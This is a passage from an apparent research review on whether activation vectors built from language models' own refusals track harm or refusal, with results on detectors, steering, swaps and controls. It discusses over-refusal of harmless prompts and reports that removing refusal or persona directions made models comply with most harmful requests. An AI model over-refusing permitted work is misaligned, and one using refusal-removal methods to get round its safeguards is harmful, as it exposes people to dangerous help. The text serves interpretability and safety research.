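Latent Guard's advantage on refused harmless prompts also looks uncertain. Among harmless prompts that the other models refused equally often, it still gave higher scores to those the model itself refused in six of the 15 models, mostly ones that refuse a lot. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard wrongly flagged it at the end of the instruction, apparently because of its wording. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard wrongly flagged it only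 at the end of the template, apparently because of the refusal.

Neither detector did well on harmful prompts that the models answered. At the threshold used in the table, Latent Guard at the end of the template caught 18% of these prompts, compared with 94% of those the models refused. Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of the answered prompts. However, phrase matching decided which replies counted as answers, and many of these replies were hedged or were refusals in unusual words. In a sample of 135, only 13 gave harmful help. The models had therefore not really accepted some of the "answered" prompts that Latent Guard caught.

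Better methods may extract more information from the activations. Mishra and colleagues found that probes trained on 2,000 examples per group ranked persuasive prompts better than a sentence-embedding classifier did in all 15 models. Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Safety From Within* that SIREN, a detector built on a model's internal states, outperformed leading open guard models and generalised better to unseen benchmarks. That is good evidence that activations help detect harm, but strong benchmark scores alone don't show that a detector is independent of refusal.

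### Agreement with harm and with refusal

Psychologists and social scientists have long had to test measures of things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. Li and colleagues apply two standards from those fields to measurements based on language-model embeddings. Convergent validity requires a measure to agree with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity requires it to remain distinct from measures of other concepts. Li and colleagues also warn against "measurement by renaming", in which researchers name a convenient geometric quantity after the concept they care about.

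A harm vector should therefore agree more closely with human labels or a written policy than with the model's refusals. In the 1,000-prompt example, the self-labelled vector fails this test because its AUROC is higher for refusal than for harm. The externally labelled vector also fails, but narrowly, and the vector from accepted prompts passes.

Comparing the two AUROCs is fair only when the two sets of labels are equally reliable. If annotators are inconsistent and refusals are easy to record, even a perfect harm vector may appear to agree better with refusal. The comparison is simpler on the disagreement prompts, where "harmful" and "refused" are always opposite labels, so an AUROC above 0.5 for harm means an AUROC below 0.5 for refusal.

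A score normally agrees with refusal to some extent, even when it is computed without access to the model. Among harmful prompts, Mishra and colleagues' word-frequency classifier ranked those a model refused above those it answered with an AUROC of 0.62. Latent Guard's AUROC at the end of the instruction was modestly higher, at 0.71.

To isolate each model's own influence, they took the prompts that one of two models refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which model A's score predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for model B. Their statistic is

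$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

If both scores depended on the text in the same way, a value of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, and the statistic would be zero. The statistic is positive when each score follows its own model's refusals. Latent Guard had a median of 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the template. The probability that a response opens with a refusal, which should follow the model's decision closely, gave 0.45.

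This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that refusal is much more prominent at the end of the template, without relying on the doubtful clusters. Both models read the same prompts, so shared effects of wording and punctuation cancel. But the earlier activations detected harm poorly, so their independence from refusal doesn't make them a good measure of it.

On the same prompts, Latent Guard's AUROC for harm was 0.80 at the end of the instruction and 0.93 at the end of the template. A researcher who checked only agreement with external labels would choose the second version, even though it follows the model's refusals more closely. The pattern held across all 38 of the study's activation-based detectors. On the reworded prompts, every detector that clearly caught more harm than the model's refusals did also had a high value of the statistic.

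The statistic can't detect causes of refusal that all the models share. If every model refuses the Python question because of the word "kill", the question never appears among the prompts on which two models differ. External labels are still needed to show that the refusal was a mistake.

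## Testing a vector on behaviour it was not built from

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so even a correctly labelled set of ordinary requests contains few prompts that separate harm from refusal. Researchers can find more by using other kinds of request. For example, a model has no reason to refuse when a user asks it to classify a threat, even though the text is harmful, and it may decline a harmless question because it doesn't know the answer.

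### Rival predictions

The table shows how three kinds of vector should score five situations. It includes alarming wording because a vector for wording can easily look like a vector for harm.

| Situation | Vector for harm | Vector for refusal | Vector for alarming wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model classifies the sentiment of a violent threat | High | Low | High |
| The model declines to say who wrote a novel that doesn't exist | Low | High | Low |
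| The model refuses the Python question | Low | High | High |
| The model refuses to explain how to build a bomb | High | High | High |
| The model solves a maths problem | Low | Low | Low |

All three vectors give similar scores on the bomb request, and they also do so on the maths problem, so neither prompt can show what a vector represents. Most benchmark prompts are of these two types.

A request to classify a threat contains harmful text, but the request itself is harmless. A vector for harmful content should therefore score it highly, and a vector for harmful requests should not. The researcher needs to choose which kind of harm the vector is meant to represent before seeing the scores, because otherwise either result could count as a success.

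A mixed vector can also give the same results as a pure one. In the 1,000-prompt example, the self-labelled vector had weights of 0.77 on harm, 0.73 on wording and 1.00 on refusal, and the cutoff between its groups was 1.26. The violent threat would score 1.50 and the question about the novel 1.00. The vector would flag only the threat, as a harm detector should, even though refusal is its largest component. A threat in plain wording would show that the vector is mixed, because it would score 0.77, below the question about the novel.

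Models sometimes refuse to translate or classify a passage because of its content. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that in Llama-3.1-8B's middle layers, the representations of these wrongly refused tasks lay among those of answered examples of the same task and away from those of refused harmful requests. The direction from answered to wrongly refused tasks had a cosine of 0.41 with the usual refusal direction. If both directions contained only refusal, the cosine should be much higher. But harmful requests also differ from translation tasks in format, which may explain part of the gap.

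### Declining for lack of information

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether signals of safety refusal also appear when a model lacks information. They assembled 213 sets of four prompts, keeping the topic and format the same within each set. One prompt asked about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, another asked for something unsafe or private, and the other two were answerable versions of these.

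The researchers trained a classifier on activations to separate the unsafe prompts from their safe versions. The models refused every unsafe prompt and answered every safe one, so the classifier could have learned to detect either harm or refusal. They then applied it to the unknowable prompts and their answerable versions, where a classifier that detected only harm should have been close to 50% accurate. Across six models its accuracy was 80% to 86%, about the same as on the safety prompts (82% to 86%), which suggests that it relied heavily on refusal.

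Another possible explanation is that some questions about fictional people or systems looked more suspicious than their answerable versions, since the topics included personal data and cybersecurity abuse. The reverse test gave a much weaker result. Classifiers trained on the unknowable prompts were 95% to 96% accurate on prompts of that kind but only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts. They may have learned to recognise invented names, which would not help them identify unsafe requests.

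*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) built an abstention direction from harmless questions with missing evidence, no solution or a false premise. Its cosine with the usual safety-refusal direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across three models. The two directions also produced different replies. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama said there was no record of such a person when steered with the abstention direction, and that it couldn't provide that information when steered with the safety direction.

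Subtracting the abstention direction also weakened refusals of harmful requests, although that direction was built without harmful prompts. An effect on such refusals is therefore not enough to show that a vector represents harm.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports similar crossover in Qwen3-4B between ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful instructions. The prompts came in pairs that shared a template. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and adding "2006" makes it clear. Directions from these pairs steered the model more strongly than directions from separately collected datasets. The harm pairs were less closely matched because they replaced both the action and its object. One pair kept the format but changed the topic from picking a lock to planning meals.

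### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026) computes directions for a wider range of behaviour, with eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance that include crime, hate speech, incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat it as human. Each direction is typically the mean activation for 32 prompts that called for a refusal or another non-compliant reply, minus the mean for 32 harmless prompts. The labels came from the benchmarks, so these are not self-labelled vectors.

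They then steered Gemma 2 9B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of each type that Gemma refused when steered with six of the directions, each at two strengths.

| Direction | Cosine with general safety | Strength 30: harmful / harmless | Strength 60: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 |
| Crime | 0.73 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
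| Unqualified advice | 0.51 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 |
| Treating the model as human | 0.23 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |

The directions differ by more than sampling noise, since repeated samples from one category gave average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. But a cosine of 0.51 is weak evidence that two categories share a mechanism, because most of the directions used harmless prompts from the same pool. If two categories and that harmless group were all equally far apart, the two directions would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the categories had nothing else in common.

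Despite their differences, the two directions gave similar trade-offs between refusing harmful and harmless requests. At strength 60, the direction for treating the model as human made Gemma refuse 100% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The crime direction gave rates of 98% and 66% at strength 30. Results at low strengths are harder to trust, because steering towards refusal should not make refusals less frequent. The researchers chose prompts so that unsteered Gemma refused half of each type, yet at strength 10 it refused only 20% to 29% of the harmless ones.

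The directions had clearer effects on the style of refusal. When the model was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand, while steering along the crime direction made it say that stealing was wrong. A direction built from incomplete requests can therefore make a model refuse without representing harm, so a high refusal rate under steering is poor evidence that a direction represents harm.

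Removing a direction distinguished the categories better than adding one. Removing the crime direction cut Gemma's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 50% to zero, but removing the direction for treating the model as human cut it only to 45%. Llama kept refusing many harmful prompts whichever direction the researchers removed.

The "over-refusal" category, one of the eleven, has a misleading name. Its direction contrasts unsafe XSTest prompts with safe ones, so its cosine of 0.63 with the general safety direction doesn't show that mistaken refusals resemble correct ones. A separate analysis in the appendix compares the two kinds of refusal. It subtracts the mean for accepted harmless prompts from the mean for refused harmless prompts, and also from the mean for refused harmful prompts. The cosine between the two results was about 0.10, whereas in the 1,000-prompt example it would be 0.78.

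The researchers conclude that the usual direction mainly reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. This is their best evidence that the direction represents harm, and it conflicts with the classifier results of Son and colleagues. But the evidence is mixed. The cosine rose to 0.39 when the harmful contrast came from XSTest, and mistaken refusals may have too many different causes for their average to represent refusal well. Representing harm may also require several directions, a possibility that *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) investigates with vectors for individual categories.

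### Transfer across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Removing a refusal vector computed from English prompts made models answer many more harmful requests in every language. Vectors from German, Chinese and Thai worked the same way, and compliance generally approached or exceeded 90%.

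This shows that the vector does not depend on English words such as "kill". It could still depend on their meaning, because a translation keeps the violent vocabulary, the topic and much of the style. The result also does not show whether the vector represents harm or refusal, since removing it would stop refusals in every language if it were either a shared representation of harm that triggers refusal or a shared refusal mechanism. Wang and colleagues measured only refusal and compliance. Before computing each vector, they also dropped harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse in that language.

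Their activation measurements somewhat favour a shared refusal mechanism. Refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, but harmful and harmless prompts separated less clearly outside English. On a separation score with a maximum of 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. However, they took these activations where refusal was strongest, and they describe their analysis as downstream of the point where the model identifies harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* also found very similar harm directions across languages, so parallel directions alone do not favour a shared refusal mechanism.

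Yoruba could provide a better test, because Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of the harmful requests in that language. A researcher could ask the model in Yoruba whether each request might cause harm. If its answer was yes but the vector gave the request a low score, the vector would be tracking something closer to refusal. A low score would be uninformative if the answer was no, because the model might be unable to interpret the request.

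### Refusal and persona

Changing a model's persona can change whether it refuses a request. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" vector by contrasting two sets of instructions, one to be compliant and one to be the opposite. Adding it at layer 20 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on 313 forbidden requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. The persona and refusal vectors had cosine similarities of only −0.18 and −0.28, so the persona vector was not simply the refusal vector reversed.

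Zhong and Li conclude that the model first computes a refusal and that persona then controls whether it appears in the reply. In support, they report that adding the refusal vector at layer 14 had little effect on Llama's refusals (2.6% refused), while adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised refusals to 65.5%.

Another of their main results is that removing the persona component at layer 20 restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%. This is less informative than it looks because they had just added the persona at that layer, so removing it largely undid the change. Removing it at layer 18 could not work because the addition came later. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and that restored refusals to 85.9%. Since the researchers always added the persona at layer 20, these results don't show where a persona would act if it came from an ordinary conversation.

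The steered Llama also complied less than its loss of refusals suggests. It bypassed refusal on only 42% of the requests, and its output was degenerate for 56%.

The study suggests a useful way to test what a vector represents, which is to compare the same request under a persona that refuses it and one that complies. The personas would need to be set in the system prompt so that they could affect every layer. The request should then score the same under both personas on a harm vector, but lower under the compliant persona on a vector for the final decision to refuse. Steering at layer 20 would not work as a test of a vector from an earlier layer, because the activations there are computed before the steering is applied.

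### A refusal signal as a practical trigger

A vector can be useful even if its meaning is unclear. *ALTSTEER*, which derives its refusal vector by splitting harmful prompts according to the model's response, compared three signals for deciding when to steer Llama-3.1: the conditional trigger of Lee and colleagues, the harmfulness-based Latent Guard, and its own measure of alignment with refusal. It tested them on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of harmful requests.

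The conditional trigger again flagged many of the mathematics problems, and Latent Guard missed many harmful requests. The refusal signal gave a more consistent boundary across both types of prompt. This supports using refusal signals as triggers in practice, although the method's proposers ran the comparison. It is weak evidence of what the signal represents, because harm and refusal coincide on both types of prompt.

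For this comparison, the researchers built the refusal signal from harmful and harmless datasets instead of Llama's own refusals. Results from the finished method support self-labels more directly. Llama scored 74.3% on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K with the trigger in place and 74.6% without steering, and it answered the same share of safe XSTest prompts in both cases. Of the prompts that activated the trigger, 96% were harmful.

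The trigger's threshold of zero needs some care, since lowering it to −0.1 reduced accuracy on Qwen2.5 from 92.0% to 44.1%.

The trigger also missed 24% of the harmful prompts in Llama. A signal aligned with refusal is likely to miss requests that the model was going to answer, where a safety method could help most. Consistent with this, *ALTSTEER* did not raise Llama's refusal rate on any of the four harmful benchmarks. It did add explanations and safe alternatives to many of the replies. Self-labels suit that purpose well, but a monitor for catching harmful requests that the model fails to refuse would need a different signal.

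### How to hold out behaviour

A random split of prompts usually puts the same topics, templates and reasons for refusal in both halves. Itai and colleagues kept their test pairs separate from the pairs that produced their vectors, but the same procedure created both. Such a test can show that a vector works on new examples of the same kind. To find out whether it works on different behaviour, a researcher has to leave out entire kinds of prompt when building the vector.

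One way is to hold out whole categories. A researcher could build the vector from requests about weapons and fraud, then test it on self-harm and privacy, with harmful and harmless prompts on each topic. Repeating this with different categories held out would show whether one topic accounts for the result. The number of categories matters as well as the number of prompts. If $n$ prompts come in categories of size $m$, and scores within a category have correlation $\rho$, they provide about as much information for estimating an average as

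$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With ten categories of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the thousand prompts are worth about 92.

The test should also use prompt formats that the vector was not built from. If the vector comes from direct requests, the test could include passages to translate or classify, and requests that arrive later in a conversation. *ALTSTEER* tested later requests by placing a harmless exchange before each harmful request. Its trigger still activated on 89.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 93.0% without the exchange. As with styles of wording, each format should include both harmful and harmless text.

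Kinds of refusal are the most useful thing to hold out when testing whether a vector represents harm or refusal. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes questions that are impossible by rule, such as dividing by zero, from those with missing evidence and those with a false premise. None of these needs to involve harm. The researcher should pair each question with a similar one that the model can answer, and keep the cases where the model responds unexpectedly. For example, if the model is asked who wrote a nonexistent novel and invents an author, the question should score low on a refusal vector but high on a vector that detects invented titles.

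The researcher should make all these choices before selecting the vector. Lim and colleagues used separate prompts to compute their directions, to choose the layer and strength, and to run the final evaluation. They fixed the layer and strength before that evaluation and held out one benchmark, TriviaQA, entirely. On TriviaQA, the abstention direction made models abstain on 88% to 93% of questions they had previously tried to answer.

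Researchers also need to define a refusal in advance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives written rules for borderline replies. For example, a vague deflection counts as a refusal, and a request for missing details counts as ambiguous. Other researchers might classify these replies differently, but setting the rules early prevents anyone from choosing the definition that favours the vector. If a researcher changes the vector because it failed, the next version needs new held-out categories, because the old ones have influenced its design.

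## What changing activations can show about a vector's meaning

A vector's scores can match the right labels on every kind of prompt even if the vector has no effect on what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations and observing the output. This gives evidence about cause and effect, but it shows what the vector means only if vectors with other meanings would have changed the output differently.

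### From more refusals to a claim about harm

People often infer that a vector represents harm from the refusals it causes. Written out in full, the inference has five steps.

1. Adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests more often.
2. Adding other vectors of the same length does not.
3. The vector therefore influences refusal.
4. The model refuses requests that it represents as harmful.
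5. The vector therefore makes the model represent the requests as harmful.

The first three steps are often well supported. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, made Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmless questions by adding a single direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts, and adding more directions hardly increased the effect. But the fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth, because a model that refuses everything it represents as harmful may also refuse for other reasons. The inference is valid only if the model refuses *only* what it represents as harmful. Using self-labels as labels for harm depends on the same premise, and a refusal of the Python question casts doubt on that premise. Weakening a refusal direction generally lowers refusal, but this doesn't establish the premise either.

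The 1,000-prompt example shows why a refusal count can't fill it. Let $g_u$, $g_w$ and $g_r$ be the rates at which the log odds of refusal rise along the directions for harm, alarming wording and the coming refusal. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of the self-labelled vector changes the log odds by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \alpha\,(0.77\,g_u + 0.73\,g_w + 1.00\,g_r).$$

The experiment measures only the combined effect of the two components. A model that responds only to the refusal component, with $g_r = 1$, shows the same rise as one that responds only to the harm component, with $g_u = 1.3$. Testing more prompts makes the measurement more precise but doesn't show how much each component contributes.

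The outcome therefore has to differ from the label used to build the vector. If a researcher builds a vector from refusals, chooses its layer by its effect on refusal and then counts refusals, a good result confirms only that the search succeeded. The reply inversion test described earlier uses a different outcome, the model's answer to a question about harm. Researchers can also look at the reason a model gives for refusing. Son and colleagues steered models with directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and for safety refusals, and both generally raised refusal, strongly in Llama and less in Gemma. As in the steering experiments described earlier, the explanation depended on the direction. The part specific to knowledge led to more talk of not knowing, and the part specific to safety led to more talk of safety. A refusal count would have missed that difference, although the stated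 reason could still change in wording alone.

### Harm categories without their common part

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, published by Park, Jeong and colleagues in September 2026, measured judgment and refusal side by side. The researchers studied 11 categories of harm in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each category they wrote 100 pairs of closely matched prompts, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and a plan for growing heirloom tomatoes indoors. Subtracting the mean activations at the last token of the instruction gave a vector $v_c$ for each category, and a mixture of all the categories gave a general vector $v_g$. They then removed the general part from each category vector:

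$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g.$$

The remainder, which they call a category residual, is perpendicular to general harm at the same layer. They added it to the activations for everyday instructions and measured how much more often the model said the instruction could cause harm and how often it refused.

In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals for only 1.0% of the instructions. The residual for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5.1 points and produced refusals for 7.1%. The illegal-activity residual would look more closely related to harm if we ranked the two by refusals, but less so if we ranked them by judgments of harm.

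The hate result is the more reliable of the two. With about 100 instructions, 1.0% and 7.1% correspond to one refusal and seven, whereas the gap in judgments is 55 points. This result suggests that a large change in judged harm need not lead to refusal, at least for this vector. Across all 11 categories, however, the two measures usually rose and fell together, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each model.

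Park and colleagues also compared the ranking of the categories between models.

| Models | Rank correlation for judgments of harm | Rank correlation for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The residuals' effects on how harmful an instruction seems are more consistent across models than their effects on refusal. This would be expected if models represent harm similarly but refusal depends more on each model's training. However, with only eleven categories, a correlation of 0.59 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.88, and in Qwen a couple of extra refusals could change the ranking.

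The choice of prompts creates a more basic limitation. The researchers kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal coincide throughout their data. The "general harm" they removed probably included general refusal, and each residual may still mix harm and refusal specific to its category. The removal also held only at the layer where they made it. When they added a residual at one layer, activations at later layers usually moved towards general harm, and by more than they did with random directions. A refusal could therefore still result from general harm that reappeared at later layers.

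The residuals may also represent something simpler than harm. In one of the hate pairs, the harmful prompt asks for a post mocking an ethnic group and the harmless one asks for a post celebrating it. A vector from such pairs might simply add hostility, and reply inversion doesn't separate hostility from harm. The researchers also didn't report results for random directions on the judgment test, so a general push towards answering "Certainly" could account for some of the increase. Such a push would also make refusal less likely, which is the pattern the hate residual produced in Qwen.

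### Swapping activations between matched requests

Adding a vector can produce activations that no real prompt would produce. Swapping activations stays closer to what the model naturally produces, because it takes values the model computed for one request and puts them into its processing of another. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) used swaps to find out which information affects refusal in OLMo-3 7B.

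The main experiment used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests with opposite moral standing, along the lines of planning to embezzle an employer's funds and planning to handle them honestly. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the activations for the two requests, and let $P_k$ keep only the part of an activation that lies along $k$ chosen directions. The partial swap is

$$x_A' = x_A + P_k\,(x_B - x_A).$$

The chosen directions came from contrasts between morally loaded and neutral text. For each partial swap, Reblitz-Richardson measured how far the model's scores moved along two other directions, one for refusal and one for moral disapproval, and divided that by the movement from a full swap.

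| Moral directions swapped | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of the effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept changing the judgment score, but the refusal score stopped changing after three. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as any set of moral directions, while random directions reproduced almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a single harm signal and on little of the wider moral content it uses for judgment.

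The first half of that conclusion overstates the evidence. If one harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, two-thirds comes from something else, which may include wording. The contrast with judgment is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the gap between the two is −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero.

Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on broad moral content. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions reproduced 54% of the effect on refusal and the harm direction alone reproduced 38%, but 19 pairs were too few to say whether refusal draws on as much moral content as judgment does. GPT-OSS had no swap test. Its refusal and harm directions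 had a cosine similarity of 0.977 at the end of the instruction, but Reblitz-Richardson discounts this as close to tautological because overlapping groups of prompts produced both directions.

These results matter for self-labels because a cause of refusal leaves a trace in the groups that refusal defines. Let $h$ be the strength of the model's own harm signal on a prompt, let $R$ be 1 if the model refuses, and let $p$ be the share of prompts it refuses. The average signals in the two groups differ by

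$$\bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{accepted}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h, R)}{p\,(1-p)}.$$

If a stronger harm signal makes refusal more likely, the covariance will normally be positive, and a vector computed from refusals will contain some of that signal. In the 1,000-prompt example, the formula gives $0.193/0.25 = 0.77$, the weight on harm found earlier. The swaps therefore support the claim that refusal labels carry information about harm in at least some models, and that the model itself represents this information. The same formula holds for alarming wording and every other cause of refusal, so it gives no reason to think that harm is the vector's main component.

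The amount of information also depends on the model. OLMo refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, so its self-labels would put most of them in the accepted group. Llama refused nine of ten requests in a comparable test.

The experiment measured refusal as a score along a direction computed from refused and answered requests. This direction is a self-labelled vector, so it may contain harm, in which case the score can rise with harm even if the model is no closer to refusing. In the 1,000-prompt example, moving from an accepted harmless request to a refused harmful one with the same wording raises the self-labelled score by 1.77. Swapping only the harm component raises it by 0.77, or 44% of the full amount, even though the model's response has not changed. Counting actual refusals after each swap would avoid the problem, but OLMo refuses so rarely that this would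 require many more pairs.

### When a swap gives a misleading answer

An older debate concerns whether swapping activations along one direction reveals a signal that the model really uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called the danger that it doesn't an "interpretability illusion". Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, cite that work to argue more broadly that comparisons with unsteered replies and random vectors can show that a vector changes behaviour, but not that it does so through the concept it is named after.

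A small example shows how a swap can mislead. Suppose that direction $e$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. Suppose also that direction $m$ strongly affects refusal but is 0 for every ordinary request. A researcher tests the combined direction $\hat v = (e + m)/\sqrt{2}$. Its score separates harmful from harmless requests, because of $e$. Swapping the harmful request's value along $\hat v$ into the harmless request adds

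$$\hat v\,\bigl(\hat v \cdot e\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}e + \tfrac{1}{2}m.$$

Neither request contained any $m$ before, but the harmless request now contains half a unit of it, and the model may refuse. The direction both detects harm and causes refusal, even though the model's own refusals never depended on this harm signal.

Whether this counts as an illusion depends on the claim. The direction does control refusal, so a claim about control holds, but a claim that the model normally refuses because of the signal along $e$ is false. Swapping the values along $e$ and $m$ separately exposes the problem, since neither swap has any effect. Swapping the whole plane that contains them also exposes it, since that adds only $e$. Results that disappear when a researcher swaps a larger set of directions are therefore a warning sign. In OLMo, the share for refusal stayed between 0.22 and 0.27 as the set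 grew from 3 to 16 directions, which is somewhat reassuring about the moral directions but doesn't test the separate harm direction.

### Random directions as a control

Any large enough change to the activations can disturb a model's replies, so researchers repeat an intervention with random vectors of the same length. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random vectors had no effect at a moderate dose. At a dose larger than the typical length of the activations, one of the three disrupted refusals, and 16 of 30 replies became wrong answers. An effect that appears only at extreme doses may have little to do with the direction chosen.

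Without this control, even selective and gradual effects are hard to interpret. In an earlier paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along directions for particular moral values moved the text towards those values in proportion to the steering strength. Reblitz-Richardson treats the finding as preliminary because changing any stable direction might have a generic effect. Harm directions call for the same caution. In a reply inversion test, steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harm direction first appeared to reverse 23% of its answers. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with matched lengths and a random control, the harm direction reversed none and pushed the answers towards "safe". In Qwen2.5-14B, the harm direction reversed 33%, and the causal claim now rests on that model.

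Having more effect than a random direction is still an easy test to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector with a cosine of only 0.1 to the direction that most strongly raises refusal would have about six times the effect of a typical random direction. In the 1,000-prompt example, a vector that represented only alarming wording would easily pass the test if wording influenced refusal.

A harder control uses the same prompts but shuffles the labels, so the resulting vector reflects the data without the contrast of interest. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, compared a direction derived from the model's own refusals with random and shuffled-label directions. It shuffled labels only within question categories, so that differences between categories would not be mistaken for differences in refusal. The controls covered two of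 seven instruction sets and used one random seed, so the paper claims specificity only under those conditions. The direction mostly increased refusals that cited missing evidence, but it also produced generic refusals and turned some refusals into answers.

### Competing targets

Xu and Sun propose comparing a vector with one built in the same way for a rival concept. They tested Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, against utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for its use of both theories. If $Y_t(v)$ is the score for theory $t$ after adding vector $v$, and $\bar t$ is the rival theory, the specificity of the vector for $t$ is

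$$\text{Spec}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_{\bar t}).$$

Prompting three models to apply either Kantian or utilitarian theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, separating the two by 0.75 to 1 point. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors, however, moved both scores in much the same way. In the main experiment, the average specificity was reliably below one twelfth of a point in every model. Some pairs of vectors produced identical replies.

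The vectors shared most of their direction, and the shared part resembled a request to apply some ethical theory. The part that distinguished the theories made up only 5% to 8% of a vector's squared length. The test did give a positive result for optimistic and pessimistic tones. Those two vectors shared much less of their direction, and at twice its natural strength each one moved replies towards its own tone. The main comparison used eight situations, but 24 more gave the same result.

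Researchers could run the same test on refusal. They could use the same method to build one vector for harm, one for missing information, and one for alarming wording. They would then give each reply one score for whether the model judges the request dangerous and another for whether it says it doesn't know enough. Steering with a vector that represents harm should raise the first score more than steering with the other two, even if all three increase refusals equally.

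The rival vector has to come from a different contrast, because changing only the labels may produce a vector too similar to the original for a useful comparison. For two vectors of equal length with cosine $c$, the part that distinguishes them accounts for $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. This is about 1.5% for the self-labelled and externally labelled vectors in the 1,000-prompt example.

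### Changing the answer format

A vector can also raise a score by favouring certain answers regardless of their meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that represents "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, while a vector tied to the original format should keep favouring C.

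With the original letters, steering moved the relevant difference in log-likelihood by 4.63. Under the five other letter assignments, the shift towards the old letters was still 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A part of the vectors with 15.4% of their squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. But Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter in some tests, and the vectors generally followed the meaning on another collection of moral judgments.

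Gao and colleagues also tested a published refusal vector on two Llama 2 models. It produced a large gain on the A/B questions used to evaluate it, but did not increase refusal in free replies, where the average change was −0.13 on the judges' scale (interval −0.54 to 0.18). A vector can therefore appear to produce refusal in one format but fail to do so in the format users see.

A vector's effect depends on where in the prompt the activations are taken. When Gao and colleagues took them before the answer options appeared, the letter effect almost vanished, falling from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. This mildly supports the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, which comes from ordinary instructions with no answer options and so can't encode which answer meant "harmful" in the reply inversion test. The direction could still push the model towards agreement in general, and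 the test with lettered answers suggested earlier would reveal this.

### Several directions, one refusal

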